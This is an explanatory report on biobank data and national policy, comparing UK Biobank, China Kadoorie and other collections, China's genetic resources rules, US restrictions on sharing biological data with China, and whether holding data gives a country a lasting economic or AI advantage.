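Physical samples are harder to control. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) reports that customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a smuggling ring in 2025 that had exported more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women. The state-run newspaper mentions the case alongside warnings about foreign organisations seeking genetic data. However, smugglers of such blood have usually served families who want to know the sex of the fetus, which clinics in mainland China may not disclose.

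### What changed in November 2026

The National Health Commission, which took over this area from the science ministry in 2024, published a draft revision of the implementing rules in May 2026. The clause that attracted the most attention, Article 39, would require researchers to deposit data at the China National Center for Bioinformation before disclosing genetic information in papers or at conferences. The deposit would count as their report to the government.

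The Jamestown Foundation sees this as a new way for the state to gather genetic data in its own archive. Lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present the draft more favourably, as a loosening of the rules, in *China’s HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing*. Both readings have some basis. Researchers already had to report such disclosures and submit a backup, according to official guidance from March 2025, so the state was entitled to a copy. The draft clause, whose heading calls the procedure simplified, would reduce the paperwork. But it would also put the data in one archive, where the government could find and reuse them more easily.

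Other parts of the draft were clearer concessions. A study would need approval to collect samples only if it covered more than 10,000 people, up from 3,000 in the 2023 rules. Officials would normally confirm an international drug trial within one working day if it sent no genetic information abroad. The law firm Fangda welcomed a simpler test that counts a company as foreign if foreigners own at least half of it. Fangda also listed the exclusion of scans and protein data as a loosening of the rules, although the 2023 rules had already excluded them. The draft was broader than the 2023 rules in one respect, because it explicitly covered disease information linked to a genetic sequence.

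Fangda warned that Chinese drafts often become stricter before they take effect. The commission issued the final rules on 11 November 2026, and they applied immediately. It isn't clear whether they kept the deposit clause, which Xinhua's English summary doesn't mention. According to the agency's Chinese report, the chapter on sending genetic information abroad includes "simplified procedures", the phrase the draft had used for this clause, so it probably survived in some form. A deposit would save researchers some work if it is one of several ways to report a disclosure, but if it is compulsory, the centre could eventually hold the data behind every published genetic study of Chinese people.

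### Why Kadoorie produces so few papers

A search by topic in April 2026 found 16,446 papers for "UK Biobank", 3,672 for "All of Us" and 551 for "Kadoorie". Moreau attributes the thirtyfold gap between UK Biobank and Kadoorie mainly to China's rules.

Moreau acknowledges that this method was rough. Some of the Kadoorie results concerned the Palestine Technical University Kadoorie, which is unrelated to the biobank. "All of Us" is also an ordinary English phrase, so some of those papers may have nothing to do with the American programme. A paper can also mention a biobank without using its data. Even so, these errors are very unlikely to explain so large a gap, and removing the false matches for Kadoorie would widen it.

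Some direct evidence supports Moreau's explanation. Kadoorie's researchers wrote in 2023 that the regulation limited their sharing of genotypes, and outsiders could use these data only by collaborating with them. The number of papers also seems to have stopped growing in 2021, two years after the regulation took effect.

But the two biobanks differ in other ways. UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, which gave them a long time to learn to use it. A late start is a poor explanation for the gap on its own, because All of Us opened only in 2020 and already has over six times as many papers as Kadoorie. Genotyping may explain more. UK Biobank has genotypes for five times as many people as Kadoorie, but if the number of papers rose in proportion, a sixfold gap would remain.

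UK Biobank has also had much more money for genome sequencing, body scans and protein measurements, which give researchers more to write about. The effect of this funding is hard to separate from the effect of openness, since drug companies paid for some of these data because they could use them. UK Biobank's paper count includes many of the formulaic papers that have multiplied since 2022, so the gap in useful research is probably smaller than the gap in papers.

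One way to test Moreau's explanation is to count only papers that don't use genotypes. The genetic rules don't cover Kadoorie's questionnaires or ordinary clinical data, so the gap should be much narrower for these papers if the rules are the main obstacle. Moreau did not count these papers separately. The rules seem likely to explain a substantial part of the difference, but nobody knows how much.

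### China's reliance on foreign data

Many UK Biobank papers have Chinese authors. In 2024, for example, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used blood proteins from 52,645 UK Biobank participants to predict dementia more than ten years before diagnosis. They needed blood samples taken years before diagnosis, which a new Chinese cohort could not have supplied.

A scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that about 80% of China's bioscience depends on databases in the United States and that China would need five to ten years before it could rely on its own, according to the Miami Herald. These are one person's estimates, and the article doesn't explain how the scientist reached them. "Depends" could also mean very different things. Almost every genetics laboratory uses public reference sequences, which China has already copied. Losing access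 to detailed records on American cancer patients would do more harm, because nobody can recreate their medical histories. The United States has blocked Chinese researchers from 21 such datasets since 2025, and some have responded by working with scientists in countries that still have access.

China could plausibly collect the samples in five to ten years, given how quickly Our Future Health recruited in a much smaller country. Waiting for healthy volunteers to fall ill would take longer. China could save time by genotyping the 400,000 people in Kadoorie who haven't been genotyped, because researchers have already tracked their health for about two decades. At roughly $50 a person, this would cost about $20 million, much less than building a new cohort.

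China's shortage is therefore mostly of connected data. Hospitals and universities have long collected and stored data to different standards, and the government is now trying to combine them. The GeneBank began to integrate ten databases from around the country in 2025, and the National Genomics Data Center, part of the China National Center for Bioinformation, has combined eight. A decade before these efforts, the government launched a precision medicine programme with $9.2 billion in support, according to Anna Puglisi's essay in *Under the Microscope*, a collection edited by Rolland, but money alone has evidently not solved the problem.

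Researchers can miss illnesses when hospitals keep separate records. *The Youyi Kepler Biobank (YKB)* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes records on 297,127 people who had health check-ups at Beijing Friendship Hospital between 2002 and 2025. The hospital linked these to records from its own clinics and wards, where 57% of the people had at least one outpatient visit but only 3.7%, or about 11,000, had been admitted. Patients who went to another hospital for a heart attack could therefore look healthy in the data. In Denmark, researchers would find those patients through their national identity numbers. China has such numbers too, but its hospitals would have to share their records.

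One new project is trying to use common methods from the start. Zhang Li, a data scientist at the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, is helping to build a collection of blood, DNA, surveys and brain scans from 33,000 children. More than 70 hospitals and research institutions are taking part, and the project should run for 15 years. Zhang got the idea while working in the United States, where researchers could take tissue from a patient in the morning and analyse the data that afternoon.

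The project would have nearly three times as many children as the largest comparable American study, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which enrolled about 11,900. It could help researchers see how the brain changes before and after a child develops symptoms of autism or ADHD, but it is too small to find many genes for these conditions on its own. If the children were typical of the population, about 2,000 would have ADHD. With that many cases, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a common variant only if each copy raised the odds of ADHD by about 25%. The common variants linked to ADHD so far have much smaller effects, and finding them required tens of thousands of patients from several countries.

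## Whether the country that holds the data gains most

Britain has the world's most heavily used biobank, but so far there is little sign that this has strengthened its drug industry relative to those of rival countries. China's drug industry has grown rapidly while its health data are still scattered, and the United States leads the world in new drugs although its medical records are split among thousands of hospitals and insurers. A biobank may still benefit its host, but other factors seem to have more influence on where investment goes.

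A host country could gain papers, trained researchers, company investment, drug revenue, or better care for its own patients. Some of these gains are easier to keep in the country than others. Anyone with access to the data can write a paper, and a drug's profits go to the company that owns it, wherever the data came from. Trials and laboratories, however, create jobs where they are located, and a health service can use findings about its own population without waiting for a new drug.

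### Who paid for UK Biobank's data

Sequencing the genomes of all UK Biobank's participants cost £230 million. The amounts below come from UK Biobank's *Our funding*.

| Funder | Based in | Paid | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Research Council (pilot) | Britain | £30 million | No |
| UKRI | Britain | £50 million | No |
| Wellcome | Britain | £50 million | No |
| AstraZeneca | Britain | £25 million | Nine months |
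| GSK | Britain | £25 million | Nine months |
| Amgen | United States | £25 million | Nine months |
| Johnson & Johnson | United States | £25 million | Nine months |

British taxpayers paid £80 million and the two American companies £50 million, but the American companies could use the full dataset nine months before most British universities. According to UK Biobank, the four companies also got access to its cloud platform in late 2020, while other researchers got access in September 2021. In return, the companies promised to publish their summary statistics, according to pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank releases largest-ever genome sequencing dataset*. Their competitors could then use many of the results for free.

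Britain did get some of the laboratory work. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, near Cambridge, sequenced 243,633 of the genomes over 27 months. Amgen's subsidiary deCODE sequenced the rest.

Foreign companies have a larger role in measuring proteins. UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements* lists 12 companies that paid for the first round. Eight are American, two British, one Danish and one Japanese. A group of 14 companies is now paying to extend the measurements to the whole cohort, and the British government is matching their money. The American company Regeneron is running the tests, using a Swedish method and American sequencing machines. Even a project meant to promote the British company Oxford Nanopore sends its 50,000 samples to deCODE in Iceland.

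Companies that pay for new measurements of UK Biobank's samples can normally ask for nine months of exclusive use, a short lead like the one FinnGen's partners get. The terms are the same whatever the company's nationality, so the arrangement gives Britain no lead over other countries.

Collins told the Science and Technology Committee that UK Biobank had received about £250 million from industry, £200 million from charities and £40 million from philanthropists. He agreed with Lord Drayson that most of its funding came from British taxpayers, which would put their contribution above £490 million. Users pay back little of this through access fees, which brought in £12.5 million, or 18% of the charity's income, in the year to September 2025.

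Finland got foreign companies to pay a larger share of FinnGen's costs than companies paid in UK Biobank's sequencing project. They put €150 million into FinnGen, at least seven times what the Finnish innovation agency offered, whereas companies in the UK project paid £1.25 for every £1 of public money. This comparison somewhat overstates Finland's advantage because it leaves out what Finnish taxpayers had already spent on the registries and older samples that FinnGen used.

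### Where the users are

More than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries were using UK Biobank in September 2025. According to The Independent, the Guardian reported that year that one in five of those granted access came from China. Moreau found that Britain, the United States and China dominate the papers that mention UK Biobank. Each paper counts once for every country with at least one co-author, so the count is a better measure of participation than of who led the work.

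Access is also cheap enough for scientists in much poorer countries. By August 2025, a fund backed by drug companies had spent about $39,000 to support 60 projects, or roughly $650 each. This is good for science, but it also lets other countries publish research on Britain's data at almost no cost.

Companies can use the data just as easily from abroad. Collins told the committee that more than 70% of the world's large drug and biotechnology companies use UK Biobank. A scientist in Boston can normally log in to the same cloud platform as one in Manchester, so these companies still don't need a British laboratory now that UK Biobank has moved away from downloads.

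### What Britain has gained

The clearest gains are in jobs and skills. UK Biobank employs more than 315 people, and its data attract research money to British universities. Calico, an ageing-research company owned by Google's parent, has awarded three British academic groups $8 million to develop software that compares participants' first and second body scans.

Collins also said that 500 small and medium-sized British companies use the data. One of them, Genomics plc, grew out of the University of Oxford and uses UK Biobank to build polygenic risk scores. But such companies may not stay British once they succeed. In 2023 the American insurer UnitedHealth paid £1.2 billion for Emis, a British company whose software holds many English GP records.

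The day before Collins gave evidence, the German drug company Boehringer Ingelheim announced that it would base a new AI business in Britain. Collins attributed this partly to Britain's AI scientists but mainly to its health data. That may be right, but Collins runs the biobank and so had a reason to emphasise the data.

Some findings have already reached patients. British memory clinics use UK Biobank's brain-scanning protocol, and software developed with its heart scans does in seconds what used to take a specialist 15 to 20 minutes. About 1,000 hospitals worldwide use the heart software, so most patients who benefit probably live outside Britain.

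Polygenic scores are a better example of a benefit that stays in the country, because scores built from British participants' data work best in people of similar ancestry. According to Collins, the health service is adding one to the calculator GPs use to decide who needs treatment to prevent heart disease. Collins cited an estimate that such a score can identify the 10% of people whose risk is as high as if they had familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that affects about 0.3%. But other countries with many people of European ancestry could use much the same score.

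Clinical trials are harder to move abroad because the participants live in Britain. Our Future Health hopes to recruit up to 50,000 of its members into trials by 2030. Ali told the committee that this would add billions of pounds to the economy, citing an estimate by the drug industry's British trade association. Drayson asked to see the analysis, and Ali replied that the Treasury had already reviewed it.

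Even a gain of £2 billion would be £40,000 for each of the 50,000 participants. In 2019 the consultancy KPMG estimated that companies paid the health service about £9,000 for each patient recruited to a commercial trial. At that rate, the participants would bring in about £450 million, so most of the predicted gain would have to come from wider effects such as new jobs and company investment. Those effects may be real but are much harder to attribute to a biobank.

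### Estimates of the economic return

The largest published figure is a forecast that Britain could gain over £10 billion a year if drug discovery companies had better access to its health data, reported in SCI's *Allowing commercial access to UK Biobank and NHS datasets could boost economy* (2025). SCI, a society that promotes links between science and business, commissioned the forecast from L.E.K. Consulting and used it to lobby the government for wider access.

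The estimate covers both UK Biobank and the health service's much larger collection of records. Companies could already use UK Biobank on the same terms as universities, so much of the gain would presumably come from the health service's data. The gain also depends on how much of the resulting research would take place in Britain, since foreign companies would want access too.

LEK Consulting's *Unlocking value in life sciences* estimates that, over the past decade, Britain's economy has come to miss out on about £15 billion a year. It attributes this to Britain's declining share of global drug exports and clinical trials, its weaker appeal to foreign investors, and a fall in drug manufacturing relative to the European average. UK Biobank was open to researchers throughout that decade and did not prevent the decline, though the decline might have been worse without it.

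There seems to be no published independent estimate of what UK Biobank, FinnGen or the Estonian Biobank has returned to its own country. Drayson suggested that the patents based on UK Biobank must be worth billions but offered no calculation, and most patents earn little or nothing. An evaluation would have to estimate what companies and scientists would have done without the biobank, which is much harder than adding up investments.

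UK Biobank could still be a good use of public money, because a biobank can easily be worth its cost without giving its host country a decisive advantage. UK Biobank spent £47 million on its charitable work in the year to September 2025. An extra £50 million a year for the British economy, 0.5% of L.E.K.'s forecast, would roughly match that.

### How national drug industries compare

If holding health data were the main source of success, countries with the best data should have the strongest drug industries. The new-drug figures below come from Bloomberg's analysis of an industry database.

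| Country | Health data | Drug industry |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Records split among hospitals and insurers; several large cohorts | About 1,440 new drugs entered development in 2024 |
| China | Large collections, mostly unconnected | Over 1,250 new drugs entered development in 2024; about 160 in 2015 |
| Britain | The most used biobank; central hospital records | Two of the world's largest companies; falling share of trials and exports |
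| Denmark | Linked registries on everyone | Novo Nordisk |
| Finland | FinnGen and linked registries | One mid-sized company, Orion |
| Switzerland | No biobank on UK Biobank's scale | Roche and Novartis |

Switzerland is the clearest counterexample, since two of the world's largest drug companies developed there even though the country had no large national biobank. Denmark has excellent data and a very successful drug company, Novo Nordisk, but the company's predecessors began selling insulin in the 1920s, decades before the country had linked registries.

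The United States has advantages that have little to do with how it stores medical records. It funds more biomedical research than any other country and has the most venture capital. Its drug prices in 2022 were nearly three times those in other rich countries, according to the research organisation RAND. It also has plenty of health data, from the All of Us research programme, 23andMe's customers, and a cohort of about a million military veterans. Its success therefore shows only that a country can lead without one central collection.

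Britain's recent record of attracting life sciences investment is mixed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK life sciences attracts £3bn investment, creating jobs and faster patient treatments* (2026) credits the government's plan for the sector with helping to attract over £3 billion in a year. Its examples are £300 million from AstraZeneca, £500 million from the Belgian company UCB, and £1 billion over ten years from the American vaccine maker Moderna. However, Moderna agreed to its investment in 2022. AstraZeneca had paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in September 2025, so part of its £300 million may be money it had already planned to spend.

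Other companies cut back. The American company Merck cancelled a £1 billion research centre in London in the same month, complaining that Britain undervalued new medicines. AstraZeneca and GSK, the two British companies that helped pay for the genomes, announced in 2025 that they would invest $50 billion and $30 billion in the United States. They wanted to avoid American tariffs and be close to their largest market. A biobank can do little to outweigh such reasons, especially when companies can use its data from anywhere.

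Venture capital has recovered, at least in London. *从研发、审批到落地，中英企业健康创新合作有哪些机遇和门槛* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the city's life science companies had raised £2.5 billion by November 2026, compared with £1.8 billion in all of 2025. But Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI and belongs to Google's parent company, raised $2.1 billion in May. If the London total includes that deal, the deal accounts for well over half of it. Isomorphic is best known for software that predicts the shapes of proteins, which its developers trained mainly on public protein data rather than patients' records.

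### Why China's drug industry grew

China's rise is the strongest evidence that a country can build a drug industry before linking its biobanks. Among deals in which big drug companies paid at least $50 million upfront for rights to experimental drugs, the share involving China rose from less than 5% in 2020 to nearly 30% in 2024, according to the data company DealForma. The research company GlobalData reports that China also registered more than 7,100 clinical trials in 2024, compared with about 6,000 in the United States.

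These figures measure drugs in development, many of which will fail. Moreau writes that China still lags in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, and this remains true of medicines sold around the world. Most of a licensing deal's value usually depends on the drug succeeding, so the sums in press releases are higher than what Chinese companies have earned.

Analysts usually attribute China's growth in drug development to regulation, trial speed, cost, skilled staff and capital. There is good evidence that regulatory reform contributed, partly because the timing fits. From 2015 the Chinese drug regulator hired many more reviewers and cleared a backlog of about 20,000 applications. The average wait to begin testing a new drug in people fell from 501 days to 87. The number of new Chinese drugs rose sharply afterwards, although other changes happened at the same time.

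Trials in China can also recruit quickly, because the country has many patients and treats them in very large hospitals. The Chinese company Akeso tested its lung cancer drug ivonescimab against Keytruda, the leading treatment, and enrolled 398 patients at 55 hospitals in about nine months. The median time until the cancer worsened or the patient died was 11.1 months with ivonescimab and 5.8 months with Keytruda. The American company Summit had already paid $500 million upfront for rights to the drug outside China.

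A trade official at the British embassy in Beijing told Yicai that some British biotechnology companies, especially smaller ones, now do research and trials in China for similar reasons: the work there is cheaper, faster and larger in scale. *More Than a Market* (Lucia, 2026) describes nine British companies that went to Shanghai in October to look for hospitals, research contractors, data partners and investors. One of them, Axiom Therapeutics, already used contractors in Shanghai and had discussed trials with Fudan University. Companies on a trade mission to China are not typical, but their choices show that a British company may need things that UK Biobank cannot supply.

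Costs and skilled staff are harder to separate. In a 2024 survey of 124 biotechnology companies by an American trade association, 79% had at least one contract with a manufacturer based in China or owned by a Chinese company. They may have chosen these suppliers for low prices, experienced chemists and engineers, or both. Many founders of Chinese companies had also worked abroad, including Michelle Xia, who co-founded Akeso after working for drug companies in the United States.

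Capital probably helped start the boom but explains what followed less well. In 2018 Hong Kong's stock exchange began letting biotechnology companies sell shares before they had any revenue, and Akeso did so in 2020. Investment in the sector fell sharply after 2021, while licensing deals kept growing. Companies that could no longer raise money from investors may have sold rights to their drugs instead.

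None of these explanations requires a national biobank. Ivonescimab blocks two proteins, PD-1 and VEGF, that approved cancer drugs had already targeted for years. Akeso combined the two effects in one molecule and tested it quickly. Many other Chinese drugs also act on known targets, and discovering new disease genes does little to help a company develop such drugs.

China's success is therefore weaker evidence about drugs with entirely new targets. If Chinese companies start competing mainly on such drugs, their scattered health data could become a bigger handicap. But they could keep using published genetic results from abroad, as companies everywhere do.

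### Whether the returns have yet to arrive

These comparisons involve only a few countries, which differ in size, wealth, drug prices and much else. A statistical test with six countries could not separate the effect of a biobank from these differences. Britain's decline and UK Biobank's success may have happened at the same time for unrelated reasons.

The best argument for patience is that the most valuable data are very new. The companies could not link all the genomes to health records until 2023, and researchers are still waiting for protein measurements on the whole cohort. Drugs based on either are probably many years away, so today's drug sales are a poor measure of what these data are worth.

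The companies' decision to extend the protein measurements to the whole cohort also suggests that they expect large returns. The number of patents rose from just over 750 in September 2025 to almost 1,000 seven months later. Britain could benefit more as Our Future Health starts to run trials, which have to take place where its members live.

Delay can explain why there is little revenue so far, but it is no reason to expect Britain to receive most of the revenue later. UK Biobank has no claim on the patents, and most of the companies with early access to the protein data are foreign. Collins argues that Britain gains as the total benefit grows. That is a good reason to fund the biobank, but Britain's share of the total could stay the same or shrink.

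Some gains should also appear long before a drug is approved. If the data were drawing the industry to Britain, the country's share of early trials and new laboratories should already be rising. L.E.K. found that Britain's share of trials had fallen. The government has since cut the average time to set up a trial from 169 days to 122 in the first half of the 2025–26 financial year. If Britain's share now recovers, it will be difficult to tell whether the biobanks or the faster set-up caused the recovery.

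## The national security case for concentrating and withholding data

Some officials and analysts in the United States and China argue that a country should gather as much biological data as it can and keep rivals from using it. They expect the country with the most data to make more discoveries, develop more drugs and perhaps gain a military advantage. The United States has acted on this view since 2025 by barring Chinese institutions from some of its databases. There is good evidence that gathering data in one place helps researchers, but little evidence that withholding it from another country gives the holder a lasting lead.

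### The argument and its advocates

When the China National GeneBank opened in 2016, its director, Mei Yonghong, compared genetic resources to land in the agricultural era and energy in the industrial era, according to the Miami Herald. Anna Puglisi told the US Senate Intelligence Committee in 2021 that China had built the world's largest genomic holdings, which gave it an advantage in working out how to develop medicines, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she then worked. Rozo (2024), the vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, said that AI models depend on large, good datasets, and that the data a country acquires today may matter most in the future.

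Put together, these claims make an argument with three premises:

1. A country with more biological data makes discoveries faster, especially if it uses the data to train AI.
2. The country that holds the data gets most of the benefit, through its companies, patients or armed forces.
3. Rivals without access fall behind, because they can't find equally good data elsewhere.

China's restrictions on its own data make the argument stronger. Christopher Nye and Charles Sun, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, point out that anyone in the world can download sequences from GenBank, the main American archive, whereas foreigners can't get Chinese genetic data on similar terms. Chinese scientists can therefore use both. Tamboli argues in *Protecting U.S. Genomic Data after the CHIPS Plus Science Act* that this gives them a significant advantage in precision medicine, which matches treatments to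 patients' genes. Tamboli also thinks American data are more useful than Chinese data because the American population is more diverse. This version of the argument requires only that two collections are better than one, so neither country's data need to be irreplaceable.

Mei said the advantage goes to those who have genetic resources and also know how to understand and use them. China's own experience supports this, since its institutions hold DNA from far more people than UK Biobank does but have learned less about disease from it.

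### Reasons that do not depend on research

A government might have good reasons to restrict biological data even if doing so didn't affect which countries make discoveries. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the main American rule on transferring such data abroad, is mostly about spying and intimidation. The department warns that foreign governments could build profiles of soldiers and officials to blackmail them, or track down dissidents and journalists. One embarrassing diagnosis is enough for blackmail, so the size of the dataset hardly matters. People also can't replace their DNA if it leaks, and it reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share anything.

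The risk is real, but research databases are an awkward source for spies. Most of the examples in the rule's introduction concern location data from phones. Journalists, for instance, bought advertising data that let them follow phones inside an air base in Germany where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. The best-known theft of American health records did not involve research data either. In 2015 hackers stole 78.8 million records from the insurer Anthem, and the United States later indicted two people in China. A spy would probably prefer records like these, which include names, to a research database that leaves names out. But a spy who already knew a few facts about an official might still find that official's record in the database.

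The military case for restrictions is more speculative. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Block China from Obtaining Sensitive U.S. Biological Data* warns that researchers backed by the Chinese army could use biological data and AI to fight wars or enhance soldiers' performance. Tamboli adds that an enemy might design a pathogen to exploit genetic weaknesses in the American population. Yang replies in *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies* that experts consider genetic weapons a distant prospect at best, and that a country with as many ethnic groups as the United States would be a poor target. Few variants divide populations cleanly, so such a weapon would miss many Americans and harm many people elsewhere. Scientists have already published how common most variants are in each major ancestry group, so withholding individual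 records now would do little to stop someone from designing such a weapon.

Fairness is a separate reason to withhold data. China used this argument first, and American advocates now make much the same complaint about China. Around 1996, American teams began collecting samples in China to look for disease genes, because the population was large and sampling was cheap. In 1997, the geneticist Tan Jiazhen wrote to President Jiang Zemin, urging the government to protect the country's genetic resources and build its own gene-based drug industry. Yang reports that this letter led directly to the 1998 rules.

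The American notice that closed the databases lists the excluded countries but sets no condition under which China could regain access. If fairness were the main reason for closing them, the United States would probably offer access in exchange for access to Chinese data.

### What the United States has restricted

The United States now has four main restrictions, which apply to different things:

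| Measure | Start | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database ban | 4 April 2025 | Institutions in six countries using controlled-access databases of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Open databases and published results |
| Justice Department rule | 8 April 2025 | Companies and others transferring Americans' sensitive data in bulk to the same countries | Much federally funded research, and some clinical research |
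| Sample policy | 24 October 2025 | Researchers sharing human samples that NIH money supports | A few exceptions |
| BIOSECURE Act | Signed 18 December 2025; not yet in effect | Federal agencies and their contractors using listed biotechnology companies for federal work | Private work without federal money |

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced, with two days' warning, a ban on database access for institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban covers 21 databases on subjects such as genetic variation, cancer and brain diseases, and it also halted joint projects that used them, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025). It depends on where an institution is, so a Chinese scientist at an American university can still apply for access, while an American at a university in Shanghai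 can't.

The Justice Department rule applies to genomic data on more than 100 Americans and to other molecular data, such as protein measurements, on more than 1,000, as Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting Flow of Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2025) explains. Removing names does not exempt the data. For common diseases, the 100-person threshold makes far more sense as protection against blackmail than as a way to protect a research lead. By the formula for genome-wide association studies, a study of 100 people has an 80% chance of detecting a variant only if the variant explains about 40% of the differences between people in a trait, and very few variants do. Data on a hundred patients with the same rare disease could be much more informative.

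The rule exempts much government-funded research so that scientists don't have to satisfy two agencies at once, according to Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025). NIH has filled some of the gap with its own policies. Its policy on samples covers material that researchers collect, store or distribute with NIH money, and prohibits both direct and indirect sharing, according to Mondaq's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions*.

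The BIOSECURE Act is mainly about suppliers. Companies that sequence samples can see their customers' genetic data, and Rozo notes that BGI said in 2020 it could sequence a genome for $100. The Act bars federal agencies from contracting with anyone who uses a listed company's equipment or services to perform the contract, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). Earlier drafts named five Chinese companies. The final version leaves that to the White House budget office, although two of the five were already on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

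The BIOSECURE Act will take effect slowly. The budget office has until December 2026 to publish its list, according to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025), and doesn't seem to have done so yet. Under the timetable in Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign-Linked Biotech*, officials then have 180 days to write guidance and another year to change the federal purchasing rules. The restrictions begin 60 to 90 days after that, so they could start as late as September 2028. Most existing contracts are exempt for five years.

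### How the limits widened in 2026

American agencies added several restrictions on work with China in 2026, most of which cover more than biological data. In July the National Science Foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on projects with certain Chinese institutions and their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). In August the Defense Department ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships and end the problematic ones, or risk losing federal research money.

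A proposal from the White House budget office would go much further and could stop federal funding for most research with leading Chinese universities. It drew nearly 500,000 public comments. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), citing the Washington Post, that at least 88% of a sample of 50,000 comments opposed it. The commenters are not typical of the public, but many would know how the rule would affect their work. The Senate voted in August to stop officials from finalising the rule before 11 December.

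In October the Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology, which would join semiconductors and AI among the sensitive technologies (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*). Liu (2026) reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that the proposal exempts deals in which drug companies license Chinese medicines. American companies have come to depend on China for new drugs, and the exemption suggests that the government is unwilling to cut them off. Later that month the administration also blocked imports from BGI and its affiliates, but it cited forced labour rather than genetic data as the reason (ABC News, 2026, *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*).

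Other governments are moving in the same direction. In February the European Union barred Chinese organisations from Horizon Europe, its €93.5 billion research programme.

### Effects on Chinese and American research

The database ban has disrupted work in China. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* quotes an NIH spokesperson saying that the agency was ending any projects still under way. One of the closed databases holds cancer statistics covering 46% of the American population. Scientists worldwide have used it for at least 17,000 papers, and Chinese scientists used it heavily.

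Beyond that, the evidence is mostly opinion. Within days of the ban, experts in China told Yicai that it would harm important international projects (*US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects*). Yang expects higher costs, longer timelines and gaps in some fields, and thinks the ban could weaken China's ability to develop new drugs in the long run. A year later, Chinese scientists told Bloomberg that the restrictions had interrupted some research but the full effects were unclear. There seems to be no published estimate of how many studies the ban prevented or delayed. China's boom in drug licensing doesn't show whether the ban did harm, because those drugs started development before 2025.

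Some of the burden falls on American universities too. On 23 October 2026, a year and a half after the Justice Department rule took effect, the University of California, Los Angeles, told its staff that it would review data they planned to share with the six countries. More than a dozen other universities have complied, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026). Such reviews take time away from research even when the university approves the sharing, and scientists who are unsure of the rules may avoid Chinese colleagues.

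The restrictions also depend heavily on researchers and universities being honest. GAO's *Research Security*, an October 2026 report from the US government's auditors, found that NIH relies mainly on them to report their own foreign ties and generally doesn't check unless someone makes an allegation. NIH received 697 allegations of possible foreign interference from 2017 to 2025 and found disclosure violations in 264 cases. That is a small number for an agency that supports hundreds of thousands of researchers, but it leaves out those who hid their ties successfully. A researcher can also violate disclosure rules without passing on any data, for example by failing to mention a job abroad.

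In February 2025 China put the American company Illumina on its list of unreliable entities, and a month later it banned the company from exporting its sequencing machines to China. Yang describes these measures as a direct response to the BIOSECURE bill.

### Whether AI makes exclusive data decisive

Advocates could accept that biobanks have given no country a decisive advantage so far and still argue that AI will change this. A model can find patterns across millions of records, more than any team of scientists could read. If whoever has the most data can build the best model, a country could turn a large collection into a lead that others can't match.

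The best evidence for this view comes from outside biomedicine. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines Chinese companies that sell facial-recognition software. Police departments that hire these companies often let them use surveillance video, but some departments have far more cameras than others. The study compares companies before and after they won police contracts, and compares contracts from departments with many cameras with contracts from departments with few. Companies whose contracts gave them more data went on to release substantially more commercial software, as well as more government software. Since both groups had won police contracts, the money and prestige of a contract can't easily explain the difference.

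This is good evidence that state data can help a country's companies develop products. It is much weaker evidence for withholding data from foreigners, because the study compared Chinese companies with one another and did not measure whether foreign competitors fell behind. The companies gained because the police gave them access to data, whereas most governments with biobanks have trouble giving researchers access. British researchers, for example, waited 16 years for GP records. Facial recognition software is also easier to develop than software that predicts disease, because a company can find out at once whether two photographs were matched correctly but may have to wait ten years to learn whether a prediction of dementia was right.

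DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, trained the most successful AI system in biology on data that anyone could download. The system, AlphaFold, learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which scientists in many countries had contributed since 1971. DeepMind described AlphaFold in full in July 2021. In the same week, a team at the University of Washington published a rival program, trained on the same archive, that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. DeepMind's lead came from its engineers, computers and ideas, and other groups could begin to catch up once they knew how AlphaFold worked.

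AlphaFold supports the case for concentrating data. The Protein Data Bank, the archive it was trained on, was valuable because it put the world's protein structures in one place and one format. A few thousand structures in each of 20 national collections would have been much less useful. But no country could have filled the archive alone, and scientists might have deposited less if only one country's companies could use it.

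Delphi-2M provides a test of the argument on health records. The model predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, much as a language model predicts the next word. In 2025 Shmatko and colleagues trained it on the medical histories of about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, then tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it. It was somewhat less accurate there but still made useful predictions for many diseases.

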